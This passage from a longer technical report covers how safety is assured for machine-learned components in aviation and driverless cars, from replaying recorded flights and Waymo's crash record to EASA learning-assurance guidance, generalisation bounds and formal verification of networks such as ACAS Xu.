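In conventional engineering, people support such a claim by changing one part at a time and showing that the new part is better than the old. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this argument only where the interactions among parts are simple and well understood. They cited evidence that some large programs reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

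The developers of a retrained model cannot isolate the changed part, but they can replay recorded flights through the old and new versions and examine every case where the outputs differ. The new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the rate at which the new version fails where the old one succeeded. If the developers replay 120 million hours and find no such case, the additional rate is at most about 2.5 in 100 million per hour. If the old version's rate has the same bound, the total is at most about 5 in 100 million per hour, with at least 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong.

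This argument has two practical weaknesses. First, developers often retrain a model on the same recordings they replay, and a model does unusually well on data it has already seen, so they must keep some flights out of training for the comparison. Second, if the new version would have acted differently from the old one, such as by turning left instead of right, the recording cannot show what would have happened next. Replay therefore works better for a model that recognises runways than for one that steers.

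### When the new version is probably no worse

Developers are rarely certain that an update has made nothing worse. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use partial confidence without exaggerating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. In the conservative version, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, then use the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to driverless cars.

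Suppose the developers in the fleet example are 90% sure, before a new version flies, that its failure rate is no higher than the 2.5 in 100 million established by pooling. Call this confidence θ and this rate ε. They want to claim that the rate is no higher than some value p. The least favourable prior places the whole 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p, where a bad version is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After n hours without a failure, their confidence in the claim is:

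θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

After the first million hours, this reaches 95% for a p of about 8 in 10 million. That is nearly four times better than the 3 in a million they could claim from the new version's flights alone, but about thirty times worse than the pooled figure.

The answer depends heavily on the starting belief. If the developers are only 80% sure that the new version is no worse, the bound after a million hours is about 1.6 in a million. If they are 95% sure, they can claim the pooled figure with 95% confidence before the new version has flown. A regulator should therefore examine the grounds for the starting belief at least as closely as the flight hours.

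Researchers have developed several variants for changing systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who assume that a change was an improvement and use safe operation before it to argue for safety after it. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free operation accumulates, so that few people are exposed while there is little evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that each test is independent of the last.

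Even with these methods, developers still need to test the new version itself. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars, and concluded that the models could help plan tests. But such models describe an overall trend, and one version can be worse than the last even while the trend improves. For this reason, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for some road testing of every software version.

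### The record of a driverless fleet

In 2013, American road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate at least that low. The figure follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

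The test distance needed grows quickly as the difference in safety shrinks. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, developers would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it, and if the cars were 5% safer, 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety through test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since come close to the first of these distances. According to its *Safety Impact* page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Most of those miles were ordinary service on public roads, so Waymo gathered the evidence after deciding the cars were safe enough to deploy. This record is the best real evidence available for a learned system that its developers update often.

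Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A rate based on three crashes is uncertain, but even the 95% upper confidence bound on Waymo's rate is about a seventh of the human rate.

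The human baseline involves some judgement. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but not for the time of day. Other studies support the direction of the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The researchers read the description of each driverless crash and counted those that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, in a comparison covering about 50 million miles.

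Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It says that dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison, and that researchers treat older safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, the same way. It uses a separate internal process and a safety case to decide whether a particular release is safe enough. The published record is therefore an average over past versions, and Waymo does not present it as proof that the latest release is safe.

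There is some evidence that there is no decline behind the average. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The figure is now 82%, and more than 97% of the miles it covers were driven after those in the study. Waymo's service area and software changed a great deal in between. The method for calculating the human benchmark also changed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but a large rise in the rate of injury crashes would probably have shown.

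How much Waymo can show about a single release depends on how far its fleet drives with that release. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. By the rule of three, a release with no crashes of a given kind can be shown to be better than human drivers only if humans would have had at least three such crashes over the same distance.

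| Crash outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers in one month's 17 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | About 1,020 | 64 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | About 58 | 3.6 |
| Death (national rate, all roads) | 0.011 | 3 | 0.2 |

If one release ran on the whole fleet for a month, Waymo could measure its injury crashes fairly well, but could show an advantage in serious injuries only if none occurred. To show an advantage in deaths, the same release would have to run for about 16 months without a fatal crash. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical conclusion about deaths alone, even with every release pooled.

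Testing is much further from showing that aviation's goal is met. At 25 miles per hour, driving 271.3 million miles takes about 11 million hours. If a kind of failure never occurred in that time, the upper bound on its rate would be about 3 in 10 million per hour, nearly 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft.

The record also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. The comparison covers surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles to include them, and its current cities get little snow. In November 2026, Waymo issued recalls because its vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California had barred the cars from its freeways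 days earlier, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still have the same fault in every car if the situations that expose the fault are rare or fall outside the comparison.

### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Kalra and Paddock listed simulation among the methods that could supplement road tests. Simulation is attractive because it can produce many test hours. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at a hundred times real speed, would complete 3 billion hours in less than three and a half years.

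Rare-event sampling reduces the work further by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose low sun and a wet runway coincide on one landing in a million, and a vision model fails on one in a hundred of those landings. A tester simulating ordinary landings would need about 100 million runs to see one such failure, but simulating only wet runways in low sun would produce about a hundred failures in 10,000 runs. Multiplying the measured 1% failure rate by the one-in-a-million frequency of those conditions gives the rate of such failures across all landings. This is a simple case of importance sampling, in which testers choose difficult conditions more often than they occur in real life and then correct the estimate to account for it.

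Another technique, splitting, is useful when an accident develops in stages. The tester runs many simulations, keeps those that come closest to an accident, copies them with small random changes, and continues from there. If there are six stages and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage passes it, the accident has a probability of one in a million, and the tester can estimate this from a few thousand runs instead of many millions.

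Both techniques need an accurate simulator. The tester also has to know how often the difficult conditions occur. If low sun and wet runways coincide on one landing in 100,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low. Importance sampling can also miss failures entirely if the tester samples the wrong conditions. This is a danger with learned vision models, because they sometimes fail on image details that a person would not notice and that a simulator may not reproduce.

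The total failure rate is the rate of failures that the simulator can reproduce plus the rate of those it cannot. More simulation reduces uncertainty only about the first rate. Evidence about the second comes from real operation, where the rule of three applies again. If a system has run without failure for a million hours in service and a billion in simulation, the upper bound on the rate of failures that the simulator cannot reproduce is still about 3 per million hours, unless engineers have some other reason to think such failures are rarer.

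Simulation is more convincing as a way to find faults and compare versions. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results do not give a death rate per mile, because the sample includes only situations in which human drivers crashed, not those in which the software might create a new danger. But developers can run the same scenarios on every release, and if a release fails where its predecessor succeeded, they have a specific reason not to pool the two versions' miles.

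## Tracing requirements when behaviour comes from training data

Testing alone cannot show that software meets aviation's strictest goals, so regulators also rely on traceability. DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. When a neural network learns a function from examples, part of this trace is lost, and EASA wants developers to replace it with evidence about the training data.

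### A ground warning written by hand

Suppose an aircraft needs a warning for when it descends too fast near the ground. Engineers begin with a high-level requirement for the software: below 1,000 feet, warn the crew if the aircraft would reach the ground in less than 20 seconds at its present rate of descent. A designer then writes a low-level requirement, with enough detail for a programmer to work from. It fixes the units and compares the height with 20 times the descent rate, because dividing by the descent rate would fail in level flight, when that rate is zero. The programmer writes:

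```
warn = false;
if (valid && height < 1000 && height < 20 * sink)
    warn = true;
```

The designer added `valid`, which is false when the altimeter reports a fault. The high-level requirement does not mention it. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement, and the developers must report it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. A warning that stays silent after an altimeter fault may itself be a hazard.

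Testers work from the requirements instead of the code, so that they do not copy the programmer's mistakes. Four of their tests are:

| Altimeter valid | Height (feet) | Descent (feet per second) | Time to ground (seconds) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 800 | 50 | 16 | Warning |
| No | 800 | 50 | 16 | No warning |
| Yes | 1,200 | 70 | 17 | No warning |
| Yes | 800 | 30 | 27 | No warning |

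The team then measures structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, which the first test does by itself. At level B, every decision must also evaluate to both true and false, which takes the first test and any one of the others. At level A, testers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own. This takes all four tests, because each of the last three makes a different condition false and leaves the other two true. Level D requires no structural coverage.

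Coverage is most useful for finding code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the programmer added a line for a laboratory demonstration that silences the warning at exactly 400 feet, and forgot to remove it. All four tests would still pass, but the coverage tool would report a statement that never ran, and somebody would have to justify or delete it.

Tracing and coverage account for only some of the standard's 71 objectives for level A. Others concern planning, reviews and version control. Meeting all of them does not prove that the software is right, because a requirement may itself be wrong. If pilots need 25 seconds to pull up and the requirement allows them less, code that meets it will still give them too little time.

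### The same warning learned from examples

Suppose the developers train a neural network instead. They collect 100,000 recorded moments of flight, each labelled with whether a warning was due. The network takes in the height and descent rate and passes them through two layers of 50 units each. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A final unit decides whether to warn. This small network has 2,751 parameters, and the training program sets all of them.

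Some tracing is still possible. The high-level requirement can stay, perhaps with an allowance for errors, and testers can still write tests from it. Engineers can also trace the program that runs the network to a description that lists the network's layers and parameters.

The missing part is between the high-level requirement and that description. In conventional engineering, a designer derives the lower-level requirements from the higher ones and checks that together they cover everything in the higher ones. For learned systems, the FAA says "those links are broken". The low-level requirement is in effect the list of 2,751 numbers, and no one can point to the numbers that represent the 20-second limit. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, likewise says that a machine develops the low-level design and that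 engineers cannot trace this design directly to what the function needs.

Structural coverage is still easy to measure, but it no longer means much. The program that runs the network consists of a few loops, a check on whether each total is positive, and a final comparison. Two tests, one that triggers the warning and one that does not, will normally cover every statement, decision and condition in it, whereas the handwritten version needs four at level A. Even if somebody replaced all 2,751 parameters with random numbers, any two inputs that gave different answers would usually achieve full coverage. Coverage measures which branches the tests exercise, but the network's behaviour, unlike the handwritten program's, is in its parameters.

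A closer equivalent of a branch is a combination of active and inactive units, since the network applies a different formula for each combination. With two inputs and two layers of 50 units, there can be up to 1.6 million combinations. Testers could try to cover them, but they would not know which requirement each one served. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA review of EASA's first draft guidance from 2021, described NASA's own work on coverage for neural networks as being at an early stage.

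Engineers could avoid the problem for the ground warning because the network has only two inputs. They could compare it with the formula at a million combinations of height and descent rate in a few seconds. But if they have a formula, they don't need the network. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and there is no formula for what a runway looks like.

### Tracing the data instead

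EASA addresses this problem through learning assurance, which it set out most fully in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. EASA defines learning assurance as planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements, handles data it has not seen, and is robust. The definition closely follows the one for development assurance, but covers errors in the data and training as well as in the code. Conventional methods still apply to the rest of the system.

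Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending on the left and verification rising on the right. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing a camera-based landing aid, changed it to a W. The steps in EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a report on their second joint project, are roughly these:

1. Engineers state what the learned component must do, how accurately, and in what conditions.
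2. They collect and label data that match those conditions, and divide the data into separate sets for training and testing.
3. They choose the form of the model and the training method, and train it.
4. They verify the trained model on data kept out of training. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's equipment, which may store its parameters less precisely than the training computer did.
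6. They verify the converted model and integrate it with the rest of the system.
7. They independently check the data and the learning process, then verify the component against its original requirements.

The team must repeat the verification because a model that passed on the training computer may behave slightly differently after conversion. An auditor can also use the W to trace a requirement through to the test results. For a model that must find a runway at night, the auditor can ask for the requirement, the night images the team collected because of it, the record of who labelled them, and the results on the night images in the test set.

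#### The operating domain as a specification

Requirements for a conventional program describe what it should do with its inputs. Developers of a learned component cannot write all of that down, so they describe the inputs in much more detail than usual. EASA asks them to define an operational domain for the whole system and a more specific one for the learned component. The component's domain serves as a specification for the data.

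Carmakers usually describe such a domain through scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes describing it through parameters and categories of data instead, using an aircraft's flight envelope as the example. An "edge case" has one parameter near its limit, such as maximum speed, while a "corner case" has several near their limits at once. The categories help engineers decide how each kind of input could affect the system and whether to deal with it in training or elsewhere in the design. The joint standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing is based partly on this approach.

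Moving from the system's domain to the component's is difficult. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on how to do it, or on how to keep the two domains and the networks traceable to each other. For example, if a system "must work in rain", someone still has to decide how many millimetres an hour that means and determine how rain affects the image.

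#### Completeness and representativeness

Under EASA's guidance, a data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operating domain, and representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they will in service. Developers can test completeness by dividing each parameter into ranges and counting the examples in every combination. For a runway camera, they might use distance, viewing angle, light, weather, runway surface and the state of the lens. With five ranges each, these six parameters have 15,625 combinations, and 100 images of each would come to about 1.6 million. The team can drop impossible combinations, such as direct sunlight in thick fog, but a seventh parameter with five ranges would raise the total to 7.8 million before any are dropped.

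The method finds gaps only among the parameters on the list. If nobody listed tyre marks on the runway, the data may contain no heavily marked runways even when every listed parameter is fully covered. Hazard assessments have the same weakness because they include only the hazards someone thought of.

A data set usually cannot be both complete and representative. If low sun and a wet runway coincide on one landing in a million, a representative sample of a million landings will contain about one example, but a complete set needs as many examples of that combination as of any other. Developers therefore need a representative test set to estimate the overall error rate, and extra examples of rare conditions to test whether the model can handle them.

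The training and test sets must also be independent. Brat's group at NASA had a data set made from video, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Assigning frames at random would put a near-copy of almost every test image in the training set, and the measured accuracy would be much too high. The group instead assigned whole blocks of video to one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

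### How much a generalisation bound proves

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training examples, and EASA's guidance asks applicants for quantifiable guarantees of this kind. In one of the simplest bounds, N is the number of different models that training could have produced, n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong:

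true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The bound gets worse as N grows because, with more models to choose from, training is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck.

The ground-warning network has 2,751 parameters. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, training could have produced 2^88,032 different networks, and ln N is about 61,000. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is √(61,000/200,000), or about 0.55. Even if the network made no mistakes in training, the bound guarantees only an error rate below about 55%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

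The same formula gives weaker limits for larger models. For an image network with 10 million parameters and a million training images, it limits the error rate to about 1,050%, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the last term to one percentage point would take about 1.1 trillion images. Theorists have much tighter bounds that use facts about the particular trained network, but these are often still too loose for an engineer to use.

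Developers get a much tighter bound from test data that played no part in training. Only one model is then being considered, so N is 1 and the ln N term disappears. With 10,000 independent test images, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. If the model makes no errors on them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03%. But at that error rate, a system making one independent decision a second would be wrong about once an hour. The bound is useful for comparing models and planning the protection around them, but it is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

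All these calculations assume that the examples and the inputs in service come from the same distribution. Brat thought this likely for one of EASA's own examples, a model that predicts how fast airliners climb and descend, because past flights provide a great deal of similar data. He expected real images to differ from the training set when the task was finding runways or debris on them, so relying on the bound would lead to high overconfidence. His group instead built a series of test sets, each less like the training data than the last, and measured how quickly performance fell. These tests give no guarantee, but engineers can use them to see how far conditions can change before the model becomes unreliable, which operators often need to know.

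### Robustness and the MLEAP project

Learning assurance also includes robustness checks. Developers test the learning process by making small changes to the training data, such as removing some examples, and checking whether retraining produces a very different model. They test the trained model by changing its inputs slightly. If it detects a runway in an image, it should still detect it when the image is 5% brighter or has a little more noise.

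Defining a "slight" change in input is hard because even a small change should sometimes change the output. At 800 feet, an aircraft descending at 39 feet per second is 20.5 seconds from the ground and should get no warning, while at 41 feet per second it is 19.5 seconds away and should get one. The developers have to say where outputs should be stable and where they may switch, and for images nobody can draw that line exactly. Testing a sample of small changes can also miss a harmful one, which is one reason for the interest in formal proofs about networks.

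EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for this work. Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory and the software company Numalis studied data representativeness, generalisation and robustness. They tried promising methods on toy problems and then on complex aviation cases, according to EASA's project page, *The research objectives and expected outcome*. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that they identified and assessed some methods and tools, and put together a general development pipeline that follows the W.

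MLEAP therefore showed that a team can carry out the W-shaped process on real aviation problems, but it did not remove the limits on what a team can prove with it. EASA used the project's first findings in the 2024 guidance, yet wrote there that it had no expected means of compliance for several of the hardest objectives at the highest assurance levels.

### What EASA will accept

The 2024 guidance covers only models frozen at approval and limits how safety-critical their uses can be. EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which models train on labelled examples, only in components below levels A and B. It restricts unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, to level D, partly because generalisation bounds for it are even less mature. Research designs such as the level A runway-alignment system exceed these limits.

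The guidance also divides applications by how much authority the AI has. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, it may act automatically, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. EASA deferred Level 3, in which people monitor the AI remotely or not at all.

None of this guidance is legally binding, although EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. The formal rules began with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications that would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, much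 like the 2024 guidance.

The main change is therefore in legal force. The proposal would require developers to define an operating domain, show that their data represent it, keep the data traceable, and monitor the system in service. EASA told the trade magazine Halldale in *Navigating the Runway* that it does not currently permit continuous learning during operations, and that developers must train offline and introduce new versions through a controlled change process.

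The proposal may allow slightly more critical uses than before. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-regulation website, lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions. If EASA excludes only those, level B components could qualify, although the 2024 guidance ruled them out. EASA itself has said only that it will limit criticality at first.

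Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) says that it adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, often in a simulator. Developers can stop this learning before approval and install a frozen model, so adding reinforcement learning does not imply that a system may learn in flight. EASA's announced additions do not include learning in operation, and the formal proposal still forbids it.

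Issue 03 may also allow a one-level reduction in assurance for AI with a demonstrable net safety benefit, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on that document's opening chapters. In 2024, EASA allowed no reductions for items inside a learned component. There is a good case for counting lives saved, but an applicant would need strong evidence of the benefit before the system had much service history, and that evidence is hardest to get for rare accidents.

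EASA has not yet turned any of this into final rules. Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will fit the general specifications into the existing rules for each part of aviation. Comments on Issue 03 closed on 12 August.

The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write ARP6983/ED-324, which would serve some of the same purposes for learned components as DO-178C does for software. A first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is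 due in mid-2027.

The first issue will cover supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to level C, which is the same limit that EASA's 2024 guidance sets for airborne equipment. In its August 2025 slides, the committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but it also treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. Both can be true only if "correct" means that the model makes few enough mistakes, whereas for the handwritten ground warning it means that the program makes none.

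### Whether data can replace the trace

Critics can fairly say that "traceability" has lost most of its meaning in learning assurance. According to mefby, EASA's Issue 03 calls the operating domain a "proxy" for traceability. This proxy shows that an output occurred within declared conditions, but not why the model produced it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand or follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use.

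Defenders can reply that DO-178C never proved software correct either. It controls the steps where people make mistakes, and in machine learning many of those steps involve data. Missing night images are like a missing requirement, a wrong label is like a wrong line of code, and test images that leak into training are like a tester copying the expected results from the program. Careful records and independent checks can catch all of these. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, states that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process.

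The reply is right about human mistakes, but training can introduce faults that no person put there. Suppose the developers took most of their runway photographs in the morning and their other photographs in the afternoon. Every label is correct, and the count of images by runway type and weather is complete. The model may still learn to treat morning light as a sign of a runway. In conventional code, an equivalent fault would need its own statement or condition, which a reviewer could read and a coverage tool might expose. In the network, the unwanted rule is spread over the same parameters as the wanted one. Developers may find it by testing on runways photographed in the afternoon, but only if they think to run that test.

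The difference also matters when engineers fix a fault. If the handwritten warning comes too late, an engineer can follow the trace to the number 20, change it, and list the tests to repeat. If a network misses runways at dusk, the engineer may usefully learn from the data records that it was trained on few dusk images. But adding more and retraining may also change the network's answers at noon, and the engineer cannot rule that out from the records.

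Data evidence can therefore replace the part of traceability that checks people's work, but it is a poor substitute for the part that looks for unintended behaviour. This makes the limit at level C sensible. EASA attributes the limit to a lack of experience and accepted methods, but it also falls just below the level at which DO-178C starts to require coverage of every decision in the code. To go above level C, an applicant needs some way to examine the trained model itself.

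## Proving properties of a trained model

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs nobody thought to test, whereas a test checks one input at a time. For a learned component, formal verification could supply evidence about unintended behaviour that records of the training data cannot.

### A proof about a small network

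Suppose a network compares two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and outputs a number for how strongly they disagree. It has two hidden units, a and b:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = a + b

Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. They start with the range of each unit. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because the units cannot both reach 1 at once. That would require each reading to be larger than the other.

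The engineers then split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, b is zero and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, a is zero and the output is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible input, so the output never exceeds 1. If the limit had been 0.9, a verification program would have returned a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

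A ReLU, a common type of neural network unit, is either on or off for a given input, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A practical verifier has to use the range of values each ReLU can receive to determine whether most of them are on or off, without checking both cases.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers calculated a score for each of the five advisories in 120 million situations, which differ in the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned it by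 a factor of 180.

The collision avoidance table was too large for certified avionics, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Modern computers could easily hold it, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and older equipment had room for about 120 megabytes. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. In simulation, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. One large network took too long to run, so the developers replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation.

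The networks solved one certification problem but created another, because a network can give a wrong answer between any two tested points. Even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used to test earlier versions of the system would leave such gaps. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that particular wrong answers were impossible. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and earlier verifiers could handle only 10 or 20.

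Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities, by letting a ReLU's input and output disagree for a while and then correcting them. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after five corrections. If the search rules out every case, the property holds. Some of the results were:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours of computing |
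|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 |
| Intruder far away | Advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
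| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |

Checking all ten properties took about ten days of computing, not counting the runs that timed out. The violation in the last row was a real fault. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

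### When the computer rounds

These proofs concern real numbers, but computers round. In the number format that most computers use, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, which is larger than the stored value of 0.3. Rounding can likewise push a network's output past a limit, even if a valid proof over the real numbers rules that out.

The verifier may also make rounding errors, so its proof could be wrong. Katz and colleagues accepted this risk because exact fractions would have made the calculation at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt their equations if it exceeded one in a million, but conceded that this "does not guarantee soundness".

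Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit than they need. In the sensor example, the proven limit is 1 and the required limit is 1.5, so rounding errors would have to reach 0.5 to matter. A margin is harder to find when the property depends on which of two scores is lower, because the scores are nearly equal wherever the advice switches. As with tests, developers also have to repeat the proof for the converted model that will run on the aircraft.

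### How large a network can be

Verifiers have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of them. Like the proof about the sensors, it combines ranges with case splits, but its ranges are tighter and it runs on graphics processors. Its results on six of the competition's tasks show what current tools can handle:

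| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in a given situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays in range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simple formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recogniser | 466,000–7.4 million | Same label when the camera moves very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
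| Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when each pixel changes very slightly | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when some or all pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. VGG16 has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but each proof about it covers only small changes to one picture. One ACAS Xu property covers intruders at any distance from 12,000 to 62,000 feet. The proof for the indoor recogniser covers a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre. An airliner on approach travels that far in less than a microsecond.

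Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are difficult to verify. The ones in the competition had only two or three layers and recognised about 60% of their images correctly, while the largest language models have more than a million times as many parameters. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the task was unlikely to expose a faulty verifier because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks.

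Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One such classifier in the competition labelled 84% of images correctly on a simple ten-category test, where ordinary networks exceed 95%. The winning program proved that the label was both correct and stable for 66% of the images. Better algorithms will raise these figures, but Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network.

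A regulator would also have to trust the verifier. In a competition among verifiers, the fourth-place program gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers. The winner gave one, on problems that its own developers had designed with hidden counterexamples to catch such mistakes. The organisers eventually want each program to produce a proof that separate software can check.

### Finding a property to prove

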